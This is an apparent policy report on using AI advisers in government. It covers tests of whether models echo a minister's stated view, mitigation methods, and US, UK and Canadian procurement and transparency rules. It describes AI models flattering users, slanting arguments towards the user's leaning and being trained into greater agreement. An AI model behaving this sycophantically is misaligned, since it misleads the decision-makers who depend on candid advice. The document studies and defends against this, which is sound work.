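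Robodebt, which raised automated debts against welfare recipients, is also an awkward example of software cutting ministers off from the truth, because people removed a warning before the software sent its first letter. Australia's Royal Commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice that the scheme would need a change in the law, and that the proposal for cabinet left this out. To test Niu's theory, auditors would have to check random samples of decisions in more and less digital agencies, whether or not anyone had complained. If error rates stayed the same while public reports fell, that would support the theory.

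### Human and AI advisers compared

The balance differs from one quality to the next.

| Quality | Human advisers | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Can volunteer a warning, but may soften it to protect a career | Raise some objections, but favour the side the user leans towards |
| Independence | Depend on the minister or department for their prospects | Depend on the developer's training and the operator's instructions and documents |
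| Expertise | Know the files, the people and what failed last time | Cover almost any subject, but may lack local or unpublished knowledge |
| Confidentiality | Have duties of secrecy, but can leak | May store what people type, depending on the product |
| Cost of dissent | Can lose access or promotion | Lose nothing |
| Separate voices | Several people, though their hierarchy may merge their views | One model, however many offices consult it |

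A model risks nothing by objecting, which should make objections more common, but a minister can also ignore them without consequence. An official who risks his next job to oppose a rent cap shows that he takes the problem seriously, and if the minister overrules him, he can put his objection on file or resign. When a model lists ten objections on request, the list doesn't show how serious each one is, so the minister has to work out for herself which of them matter.

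Confidentiality also affects candour. A minister may tell an official about a secret deal with another party, and advice that ignores the deal could be useless. Fourie and colleagues warn that a model's provider may store what users type or use it to train later systems. Governments favour in-house tools partly for this reason, but David Black, quoted in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, says many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones anyway. This is his impression, not a count. If he is right, some secrets have already reached outside companies, and a minister who asks both her officials and a chatbot may be getting the same chatbot's advice from both.

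Whether AI is more prone to agreement than officials are depends a good deal on how the minister asks. If she keeps her opinion out of the question, a model with no memory of her may well give a more candid answer than an official who has known her view for years. If she states her opinion first, a secure official with a professional duty to object is probably the better adviser. An official who is afraid to disagree with her is unlikely to be better than a chatbot in either case.

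### An extra adviser or a replacement

A minister gains much more from AI advice if she keeps her human advisers. Suppose a policy has a serious flaw that her officials would catch 70 per cent of the time and a model would catch 60 per cent of the time. If they miss flaws independently, she hears about this one 88 per cent of the time when she uses both, because both miss it in only 12 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.4). If the model replaces the officials, she hears about it only 60 per cent of the time, which is less often than with the officials alone.

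Officials may also make less effort if they know that a model will check the policy too. In this example, the minister would be worse off than with officials alone only if the officials' own rate fell below 25 per cent, which would bring the combined figure below 70 per cent. It matters more that the two advisers are independent. If the officials draft their advice with the same model, they will tend to miss what it misses, and most of the gain will disappear.

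For now, AI mainly assists British officials rather than replacing them. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a quarter of respondents to the 2025 Civil Service People Survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. But AI could replace advisers gradually. A ministry might give a model to a team of twelve housing analysts, leave vacancies unfilled, and end up with three who check its drafts. Those three could still correct a wrong figure, but they might no longer know enough about landlords to notice that a draft had left out the main objection. Fourie and colleagues warn of such a loss of skill and advise governments to keep the capacity to do the work without the model.

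## How can an AI adviser be tested and used so that it disagrees when it should?

A ministry can measure how far an AI adviser's advice follows the views of the person asking before it signs a contract. The test requires a few dozen briefs and a minister who pretends to have changed her mind. Even if the model passes, the ministry still needs careful working methods, because the model can agree too readily when someone words a question differently.

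### A test to run before buying

Officials first collect, say, 60 briefs on the kinds of decision the ministry makes. They write two versions of each, which differ in a single sentence. In a brief on a rent cap, for example, the minister says she is leaning towards the cap in one version and against it in the other. The system prompt, documents and answer format stay the same, and every answer must end with one recommendation from a fixed list. Each version goes into a new conversation with memory switched off, so the first answer can't affect the second.

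Before anyone sees an answer, officials list the main arguments on both sides of each brief. A colleague then blacks out any mention of the minister's leaning in the answers, and two people mark which of the listed arguments each answer raises. Conlon and Schwardmann used much the same design to compare commercial models, with a list of 201 arguments for their 30 tasks. They used a language model to do the marking, and its marks agreed closely with those of human assistants on a sample, so a ministry could also save some labour by using a model.

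The marks give the first of two measures:

argument gap = chance that an answer raises an argument if it supports the leaning − chance if it opposes the leaning

Suppose officials list three arguments for and three against in each of 60 briefs, or 360 in all. Each argument supports the minister's leaning in one version of the brief and opposes it in the other. If the model's answers include 216 of the arguments (60 per cent) when the arguments support the leaning and 126 (35 per cent) when the arguments oppose it, the gap is 25 percentage points. An argument that the model includes in both answers does not affect the gap, however obvious it is.

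The second measure uses only the recommendations:

flip rate = briefs on which the recommendation changes with the leaning ÷ all briefs

If 12 of the 60 recommendations change, the flip rate is 20 per cent. With so few briefs, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 10 to 30 per cent, and halving its width would take four times as many briefs. Some recommendations would have changed even if the prompt had not, because the model's output is partly random. Officials can measure this by sending identical prompts twice. If 5 per cent of the recommendations change between the two runs, the minister's leaning accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 27.

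A model can have a flip rate of zero and still mislead. It might recommend the rent cap in both versions, but give a minister who favours the cap five reasons for it and one against, while giving a minister who opposes it equal numbers of each. The ministry therefore needs to measure both the flip rate and the argument gap. First replies are a fair guide to longer conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot had an argument gap of 23 points in its first replies and 29 points over whole conversations.

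A trial period in which ministers rate the adviser can't replace the test. Bo and colleagues found that users often don't notice flattery, and Cheng and colleagues found that users were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side.

### How the minister states her leaning

Testing a model with only one wording can make it look much more independent than it is. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models from more than twenty suppliers about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than when the user asked only the question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

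Older models tended to agree more when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked the plain question, while many newer ones agreed less. One recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed 28 points less when the user added "right?" but 48 points more when the user said they had "settled on" the option. A ministry that tested this model only with "right?" would miss its tendency to agree with a minister who says she has already decided.

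Parikh suspects that developers may have trained newer models against requests like these, though the experiment can't confirm it. Either way, testers should write new wordings for each round. Parikh's test costs only about a dollar per model, but it allowed only one-word answers and included no policy questions, so the argument gap could be larger or smaller in full briefs.

Officials should also count changes towards the minister's leaning separately from changes away from it. A total of 12 changes could mean that the model's advice moved towards her leaning 12 times, or that it moved towards it six times and moved away from it six times for no good reason.

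### Why some briefs need known answers

An adviser that always disagreed would be as useless as one that always agreed, because its advice would still depend only on the minister's opinion. It would tell a minister who favours the cap to drop it and a minister who opposes the cap to adopt it. The table compares four imaginary advisers.

| Adviser | Flip rate | Argument gap | Correct when the answer is known |
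|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the minister | 100% | Strongly positive | 50% |
| Always opposes the minister | 100% | Strongly negative | 50% |
| Rejects every proposal | 0% | Zero | 50%, if half the proposals are sound |
| Judges each proposal well | Near 0% | Near zero | High |

An adviser that rejects everything gets perfect scores on both measures, and only briefs with known answers can detect it. Officials can write some of these themselves. For example, an annex might show that a scheme costs twice its legal budget, so the model should advise against it whatever the minister wants. Officials can also use completed policies with audited results, as long as those results were not in the model's training data.

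*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that a test that presents only one side of a question can mistake a model's own preference for flattery. A small, older model, Llama-3-8B, agreed nine times in ten with a user who thought books better than films, but it rejected the opposite view about as often, so it favoured books whatever the user thought. On seven of 25 topics, including cats against dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took, 93 per cent of the time on average.

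Buchan then altered the model's internal activity to make it less agreeable. Agreement on those seven topics fell by 89 per cent, but agreement with plainly true statements, such as "the Earth is round", also fell by 20 per cent. Testing only false statements would not have revealed this damage, because the model hardly ever agreed with them even before the change.

A good adviser must also change its answer when it has reason to. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of prompts about African-language content, mentions a benchmark that scores resistance to misleading pressure separately from acceptance of genuine corrections. A ministry could copy this by adding a third version of some briefs, in which the minister supplies a corrected annex that brings the scheme within budget, and checking that the adviser changes its recommendation.

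Most research on sycophancy has used questions of opinion, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies changes in factual answers instead. A ministry needs to test its AI adviser on both kinds of question. Opinion questions are closer to its real decisions, few of which have an agreed answer. But it also needs questions with agreed answers, because without them it can't tell justified objections from habitual ones.

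### Keeping the minister's view out of the question

The simplest precaution is not to tell the model what the minister thinks. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared answers to 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships and health with answers to the same questions rewritten as statements of opinion, ten for each question. Answers to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, but answers to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy on the researchers' scale. Sycophancy was greater when the user sounded convinced, and when the opinion began with "I believe" instead of "the user believes".

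Some of this difference is to be expected, because a plain question contains no opinion to agree with. The researchers' second experiment is more useful to a ministry. They had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it, so that "I am convinced that a rent cap will help tenants" would become "Will a rent cap help tenants?" On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, answers to the original statements scored 1.13, and telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced this to 0.51. Rewriting the statements as questions reduced it further, to 0.16 when one model did both steps and to −0.55 when a second model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. Using two models probably worked best because the one that answered never saw the opinion.

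Two of the three models in this study also graded the answers, and none of the topics was political. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary of the study, adds that the prompts were artificial and each conversation had only one turn. But a private secretary could do the rewriting with almost no effort, so the evidence doesn't have to be very strong to justify it.

A question can favour an answer even if it states no opinion. In Parikh's experiment, models answered yes to 71 per cent of questions like "Should I go with Luna?", 48 per cent of those like "Is Luna the better choice?", and 31 per cent when the question also named the alternative. Asking a model to compare the cap, a building subsidy and no change is therefore better than asking "Should we go ahead with the cap?"

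A minister can't rely on sounding either confident or unsure to prevent sycophancy, because the evidence conflicts. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy towards confident users, while Parikh found that "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than "right?". The studies used different sentence forms, which may explain the conflict.

The minister should still tell the model her aims. If she says she wants lower rents without a fall in the number of homes, it can assess the options against that aim without being told which one she prefers.

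### Asking for the opposite case

Sometimes the model has to know the minister's view, for example when she wants comments on a draft speech. An instruction not to flatter her is unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured sycophancy in six models with a score that compares how often a model gives an answer when the user hints at it and when the user hints at the opposite:

S = log₁₀ (share giving the answer when the user hints at it ÷ share when the user hints against it)

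A score of zero means the hint has no effect. If a model answers "yes" to 60 per cent of questions when the user suggests yes and to 30 per cent when the user suggests no, the ratio of the two rates is 2 and the score is about 0.3. On contested questions from debate websites, the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" lowered the score in some models and raised it in others. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain.

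A prompt that showed the model a set of reasoning steps did much better. It contained ten worked examples in which the model identified the user's assumption, considered what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, set both aside and then gave its final answer. For users who sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict such users, and the prompt strengthened that tendency, so a ministry should rerun the known-answer briefs after adding such a prompt.

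Ministers can do something similar by hand. The Swedish prime minister's habit of asking for the opposite view is a rough version. A minister could go further and ask for the strongest case against the cap that the finance ministry would sign, including the figure the case depends on most. Someone from the finance ministry can then judge whether the case is serious.

An objection the minister asked for is still a weaker warning than one from a model that wasn't asked to object and didn't know her view.

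### Devil's advocates, human and artificial

Human groups have a similar problem when someone is told to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared people who sincerely disagreed with people asked to play devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant discussed a compensation case with others whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some groups another member argued for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had assigned that role, with the same wording in both cases.

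*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In the paper's own experiment, sincere, unprompted dissent produced more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who the group knew believed the opinion he or she was assigned to defend.

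Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. The nearest substitute she knew of was a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After choosing a share to buy, its staff spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, then have to answer questions about them. She gave no figures on whether this improved the firm's results. A minister could ask the officials who designed the rent cap to write such a memo, which would make them think through the objections themselves instead of reading a model's list.

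Nemeth's findings suggest that a minister will easily dismiss a model she has ordered to object, but Nemeth's experiments involved only people. Studies in which a model raises the objections are more encouraging, though they measure different things. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and a "junior" whose bonus the seniors controlled. In one of two discussions, GPT-4o added a counterargument after every eight messages. Satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and from 4.1 to 5.0 among juniors. But the juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up, and the study could not show whether the groups made better decisions, because the tasks had no correct answer.

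Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining these facts. A cabinet is in a similar position when the housing ministry knows about rents and the finance ministry about building costs.

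In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the discussion, summarised what people had said, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had not been told which candidate was best. All three members chose correctly in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (33 per cent), and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (57 per cent). Where the model addressed the whole group, members also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

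The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocacy, because the same groups also got summaries and prompts. Part of it may have come from better coordination, since a correct result required a unanimous vote and groups with the model were much more likely to reach one. Even so, the study suggests that a cabinet committee could usefully have a model only ask each ministry what it knows, which leaves less room for flattery than having it recommend a policy.

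### Officials write first

Officials who read a model's draft before forming a view are no longer an independent check on it. In the earlier example, officials and a model working independently caught a serious flaw in 88 per cent of cases. If reading the draft first halved the officials' chance of noticing a flaw that the model had missed, the figure would fall to 74 per cent, only four percentage points above what officials caught alone.

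If officials write and date a one-page assessment before they open the model's answer, they keep most of that independence, and a reader can later see what they changed. They may still abandon their own view, since people in the municipal forecasting experiment gave their first judgment little weight once they had seen the AI advice. Officials should therefore send the minister both documents, not a merged version.

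### Models from different developers

A ministry could put the same brief to models from three companies. If each model followed the minister's leaning on 15 per cent of briefs, independently of the others, all three would follow it on the same brief only about once in 300 briefs. But if the same sentence in a brief leads all three to follow the minister, they could do so together on as many as 15 per cent of briefs. Parikh's result, in which nearly every model gave way to a user who had settled on an option, suggests that the true figure is well above one in 300.

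Models differ in how much a hint changes their answers. When Bhalla and Gligorić asked six models to judge personal disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged a score of 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13. This means a hint made an answer about 3.3 times as common with Mistral and about 1.3 times as common with Claude. A ministry may therefore gain more from choosing the model that does best in its own test than from averaging the answers of three models. Adding a model from a second developer helps more against political slant and factual errors, which developers are less likely to share. Officials should show the minister where the models disagree rather than report a majority vote.

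### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also try to remove sycophancy during training. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* describes a method that finds signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and lowers the score of answers that show them. The method reduced sycophancy in several open models. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, which suggests commercial developers have made progress too.

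Ordinary training still pushes models toward agreeing with users. Parikh compared published versions of four open models from before and after the later stages of training, and found that those stages raised agreement with a user's stated choice in all four. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the extra agreement rose from 19 to 42 points during the step that trained the model on human or machine preferences between answers.

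A ministry that buys a finished model has little influence over any of this, but it can make the paired test a condition of the contract and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Choosing a method for the decision

None of these methods blocks every route to agreement, and some cost much more than others.

| Method | Main cost | What can still produce agreement |
|---|---|---|
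| Withholding the minister's view | The model can't comment on her reasoning | Memory, documents or a system prompt that reveal her view |
| Asking neutrally | Somebody has to rewrite her questions | A list of options that leaves out the best one |
| Requesting the opposing case | More to read, and weak objections may look important | A feeble case that leaves her more confident |
| Having officials write first | Much of the time that AI was meant to save | Officials who already know what she wants to hear |
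| Using several developers | More contracts and security checks | The same leading question or one-sided documents for every model |
| Training or prompting against sycophancy | Needless objections, even to true statements | Wordings that the developer didn't train or test for |

For a routine letter, a neutral question is probably enough. A rent cap justifies most of the steps listed, and their order matters. Officials first write their own assessment, while a private secretary sends the model the minister's aims and a list of options, but not her preference. The officials then compare their assessment with the model's answer and ask the model for the best case against the leading option. The minister reads all of this before she tells anyone in the room what she thinks.

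## Who controls what an AI adviser says, and what should the public be able to see?

A ministry can follow all of these methods and still get worse advice if somebody changes the adviser. The developer, a reseller, the officials who run the system, the staff who type the questions and the minister herself can all do that. An outsider who sees only the final answer can rarely tell whether any of them made it more agreeable.

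### Hands on the adviser

The developer has the widest reach. It can change what it rewards in training and release the new version under the same product name, giving every ministry that uses the product a more agreeable adviser within days. OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o more agreeable in this way in April 2025. Fourie and colleagues point out that suppliers often switch AI tools on by default and can change their terms without notice, so an office may come to rely on choices that nobody there made.

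Governments often buy a model from a company that didn't build it. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) tells US agencies to expect less information from suppliers further removed from the developer. A reseller or software integrator can also add its own system prompt or filter. The ministry may then be using three layers of instructions, only one of which it wrote.

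The instructions and documents that a ministry adds can do just as much harm. An instruction to "support the government's agreed priorities" looks routine, and someone reading the answers would not know it was there. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, adding one instruction to make users feel confident doubled the chatbot's preference for arguments on the users' side. Officials also choose the documents, and they may have interests of their own. In Albania, prosecutors suspect that leading officials at the agency that built Diella rigged tenders.

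An aide can get a favourable answer without a leading question by asking again, because the model's output is partly random. Suppose the model recommends the rent cap three times in ten when the question is neutral. An aide who asks up to five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation for the cap (1 − 0.7⁵), and can put that one in the minister's folder. The minister would see a genuine answer to a fair question, and only a record of the discarded attempts would show that the aide had picked it from several.

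The minister can get the same result without changing the system. If she thanks her staff for supportive answers and sends back critical ones, they will soon learn to bring her the supportive ones.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US federal government has used its contracts to set terms for a model's viewpoint. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to state uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If a supplier breaks these terms and does not fix the fault within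 a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

Vought's memo of 11 December 2025 turned the order into instructions for agencies. It covers any language model that an agency buys and any use of it, from advising a cabinet secretary to writing letters to pensioners. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

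Under the memo, agencies must ask each supplier for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the system prompt (the supplier's standing instructions to the model) and the results of bias tests, but they can comply without seeing either. The memo doesn't require agencies to publish what they receive.

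The order targets partisan bias and does much less about sycophancy. It forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. This exception is sensible for a speechwriter who wants a partisan speech, but it also seems to allow a model that adopts its user's politics, so that a conservative secretary, for example, gets conservative advice. The truth-seeking principle should prevent such a model from endorsing false claims, but it is less clear that it would prevent the model from presenting only the true arguments its user likes.

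One of the memo's optional bias tests compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts on political topics. An agency could easily extend it into the paired test for sycophancy.

### Two sets of contract terms

Agencies have since written the principles into contracts in different ways. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause against slanting AI models. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the clause would bar contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval documents, system prompts or other settings. The lawyers note that it would bind the integrators who configure a model as well as the company that trains it.

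The GSA dropped that list from the final clause, issued on 28 September and effective from 19 October. Contractors now have to make only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Agreement with a user's stated opinion is not really unsolicited, so this test could miss it too.

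The Pentagon followed the order more closely. On 20 October it sent its buyers contract language for both principles and reminded them that compliance was mandatory, though they could adapt the wording to each purchase, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. That may be reasonable for a legal dispute, but an official could keep relying on the same model during those three weeks.

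Both documents were still in place in mid-November 2026. The Democrats' victory in that month's congressional elections does not cancel them, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), but from January the new committee chairs can summon officials to explain them. The GSA's softer wording may matter less than it seems, because the executive order and the budget memo still bind the agencies that buy through the GSA.

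### Who decides what is neutral

Supporters of the order can appeal to the principle behind a permanent civil service, that an adviser should serve governments of either party equally well. The political preferences of a developer no voter chose could reach every department at once. The order also cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. A customer may reasonably refuse a product that gets such facts wrong, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to everyone else.

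The government that receives the advice also decides which answers are ideological. The order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Suppose a labour secretary asks why two groups with the same qualifications earn different wages. A full answer would mention research on discrimination, including studies that support these ideas and others that dispute them. A supplier anxious to keep its contract might train the model to leave the subject out, even though the truth-seeking principle favours including it. The secretary would then get an answer that suited the administration, without anyone having explicitly asked for it.

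President Trump's language makes an even-handed reading of the rule less likely. At the signing he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A later administration could keep the rule and name different dogmas. Vought's version of the neutrality principle already leaves out the words "such as DEI", which makes it look fairer but also makes it easier to redirect at other views.

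Enforcement may depend on who the supplier is. Hickok writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that her organisation and others warned the budget office about Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They cited outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that appeared to question how many people were killed in the Holocaust. The administration nonetheless kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to that complaint, but the danger is real, because a government has little reason to look for slant in a model whose answers match its own opinions. Lyskawa reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (2026) that officials could also apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly.

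A government could avoid much of this by regulating procedure instead of ideas. It could require suppliers to disclose every standing instruction and to treat matched requests alike, such as requests to criticise a tax cut and to criticise a tax rise. People who disagree about what counts as a dogma can still agree on whether two answers were equally thorough. The order begins to do this, because it lets suppliers be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Somebody would still have to choose the matched requests, so the government should publish them after each test and write new ones for the next.

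### Which rules cover advice to ministers

Most transparency rules were written for decisions about citizens. Since 2024, Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required central departments to publish a record of how a tool works, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions with a public effect. A system that regularly recommended options to a housing minister might be covered, but a single question to a chatbot probably would not.

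Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to assess a system's likely impact before they use it and to publish the result. Systems with a higher impact face stricter requirements for explanation, outside review and human involvement. The directive covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, but only for administrative decisions that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. It therefore covers a model that helps an immigration officer with one family's application, but not one that helps the minister rewrite immigration policy.

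| Instrument | Policy advice to a minister | Decisions about particular people |
|---|---|---|
| US order and budget memo | Covered if an agency bought the model, except in national security systems | Covered on the same terms |
| GSA clause | Covered if the model is a material feature of the purchase | Covered on the same terms |
| UK transparency standard | Covered only if the tool significantly influences a decision with public effect | Mostly covered |
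| Canadian directive | Not covered | Covered, even if an official makes the final decision |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Not covered | Covered if the decision is solely automated and has significant effects |
| Freedom of information laws | Often covered, with exemptions for policy advice | Often covered, with exemptions for personal data |

The American rules cover advice to ministers but give the public little information about it, while the British and Canadian rules give more information, but mainly about other uses of AI. None of the procurement rules applies to a minister who asks a free chatbot on her own phone, and freedom of information law may be the only way to find out that she did. The British minister Peter Kyle's questions to a chatbot became public through that law.

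### Duties for an AI adviser

The CRAFT principles from Fourie and colleagues (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) are the closest thing to a general code for AI in policymaking. They are advisory and don't mention sycophancy, but a government could turn most of them into binding duties.

Accountability for a decision that an AI adviser contributed to requires two named people. The minister should answer for the decision, and a senior official should answer for the system prompt and the choice of documents, because the minister cannot be expected to inspect them. The UAE Cabinet promised human oversight of its lawmaking software, but that promise is enforceable only if there is a written record of which post is responsible.

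That official needs a record to answer from. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. A useful record would contain every prompt and answer, including discarded ones, along with the model version, the system prompt and any notes from the model's memory. A ministry can't count on its supplier to keep such a record. In its June draft, the GSA asked for logs that track activity without capturing any government data, which protects secrets but would show only that someone asked something at a particular time. The final clause excludes logs from its definition of "Data Outputs", one of the two kinds of data it treats as the government's.

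Niu wants the record to include what the system left out. Each important answer would come with a bundle that lists the documents the model received, the ones the search found but rejected, and the passages cut for length. A short code would give the reason for each exclusion, such as "redundant" or "too old". In the earlier example, a random choice of five passages had a 77 per cent chance of missing every critical one. If the bundle also listed the next 20 candidates, again chosen at random, that chance would fall to about 25 per cent. The bundle wouldn't list a report that nobody had added to the collection, so an outsider should review the collection as well.

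Fourie and colleagues think disclosure should increase as the model's role moves from wording to substance. Their own brief, for example, states that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and assisted with the final editing. A government might say nothing when a model corrected grammar, add one line when it summarised a consultation, and give a full account when it recommended an option. Ministers will be tempted to describe every use as background reading. A stricter test would be whether an option, a figure or an argument from the model reached the papers behind the decision.

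Agencies need notice of model updates and need to test each new version. Under the GSA clause, a contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update after four days, so a supplier could obey the rule and still report a similar change only after withdrawing it. The supplier would also have to notice the change before it could report it. The June draft more usefully required the contractor to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and to let the agency try the successor alongside it. That would give the agency time to run the paired test on both versions.

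Somebody other than the supplier should audit the results. Hickok objects that the budget memo relies on suppliers' own evaluations, and that complaints about bad answers usually go to the supplier instead of the government or the public. The memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up a way for their own staff to report answers that violate the principles. But a government that wants an agreeable adviser is not an independent tester either. Niu proposes a safety unit, separate from the team that improves the system, with the power to block a release. Niu would treat cases in which the unit had delayed or stopped a release as evidence of its independence. For ministers' advisers, an auditor who reports to parliament would be better than a unit inside the ministry.

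Officials also need a way to record their disagreement. In Niu's scheme, every important recommendation comes with a written critique, and somebody notes how the two were weighed, so dissent doesn't depend on one person's courage. The critique should come from an official where possible. Niu would also delay high-stakes approvals until the decision-maker had asked for more evidence, inspected the sources or written down a reason. Such steps can turn into box-ticking, but that is at least harder when a minister has to write two sentences of her own than when she only has to confirm that she has read the annex.

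The last duty is to remain able to work without the system. The US government can suspend a model at any time under the GSA clause, but an agency will hesitate to do so if none of its staff can still write the briefing. Low prices may encourage agencies to rely on AI. According to Hickok, xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each over 18 months, and OpenAI charged a dollar. A ministry could prepare one briefing in ten without AI, which would keep its analysts in practice and give the auditor something to compare with the AI briefings.

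### When to publish a minister's questions

Keeping a full record means deciding who may read it. A minister's questions are probably more revealing than the answers, because they show what she was worried about and whether she looked for objections. But she may ask different questions if she expects them to be published.

Publishing ministers' exchanges with an AI adviser immediately and in full would make the advice easier to see, but it could also make it more one-sided, because the questions that best challenge a minister's views are often the most embarrassing to publish. A housing minister who privately doubts her rent cap might ask, "What would have to be true for the rent cap to fail?" If the opposition could read that question the next morning, she would be wiser to ask for the cap's benefits, or to ask nothing. Officials have long made a similar argument against freedom of information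 laws. It is hard to test because no one can count the questions ministers decided not to ask.

The great advantage of immediate release is that outsiders can object before the decision is final, but it would also reveal negotiating positions and market-sensitive plans. For example, publishing a question about how many landlords would raise rents before a cap took effect might prompt some landlords to raise them.

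Delayed release removes most of that danger. If the delay is 20 years, though, ministers have little to fear from publication and voters gain little from it. With release a year after the decision, or before the next election if that comes sooner, somebody would usually still be in office to answer for it. A minister would still be somewhat guarded, but she could more easily defend having asked a sceptical question once the policy had been adopted and its results were becoming known.

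Giving access only to an auditor protects candour best, and the auditor doesn't have to read every conversation. Suppose the minister's office consults the adviser 400 times a year, and in 20 of those cases staff told the model which answer the minister wanted. An auditor who read 40 conversations at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. The auditor could publish how often this happened without quoting any prompts. However, the public would have to trust an auditor whose budget or appointment may depend on the government, and ministers seldom lose their jobs over a percentage in an annual report.

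A government could set different rules for different parts of the record. The system prompt and the list of approved sources contain no private doubts, so the government could publish them at once, apart from any secret passages. This would help lobbyists write papers that the system will favour, but it would also let their opponents see what is missing. The auditor could read the conversations from the first day. The public could read those behind major decisions after about a year, once the auditor, rather than the minister, had decided what to black out.

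These arrangements fail if the minister uses a commercial AI adviser on her own phone instead. The rules would have to treat any conversation about government business as an official record, whichever account she used, as many governments already do with private email. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce. A confidential official adviser that works as well as the commercial ones would probably prevent more of this use than the threat of punishment, which is a practical reason not to publish everything immediately.
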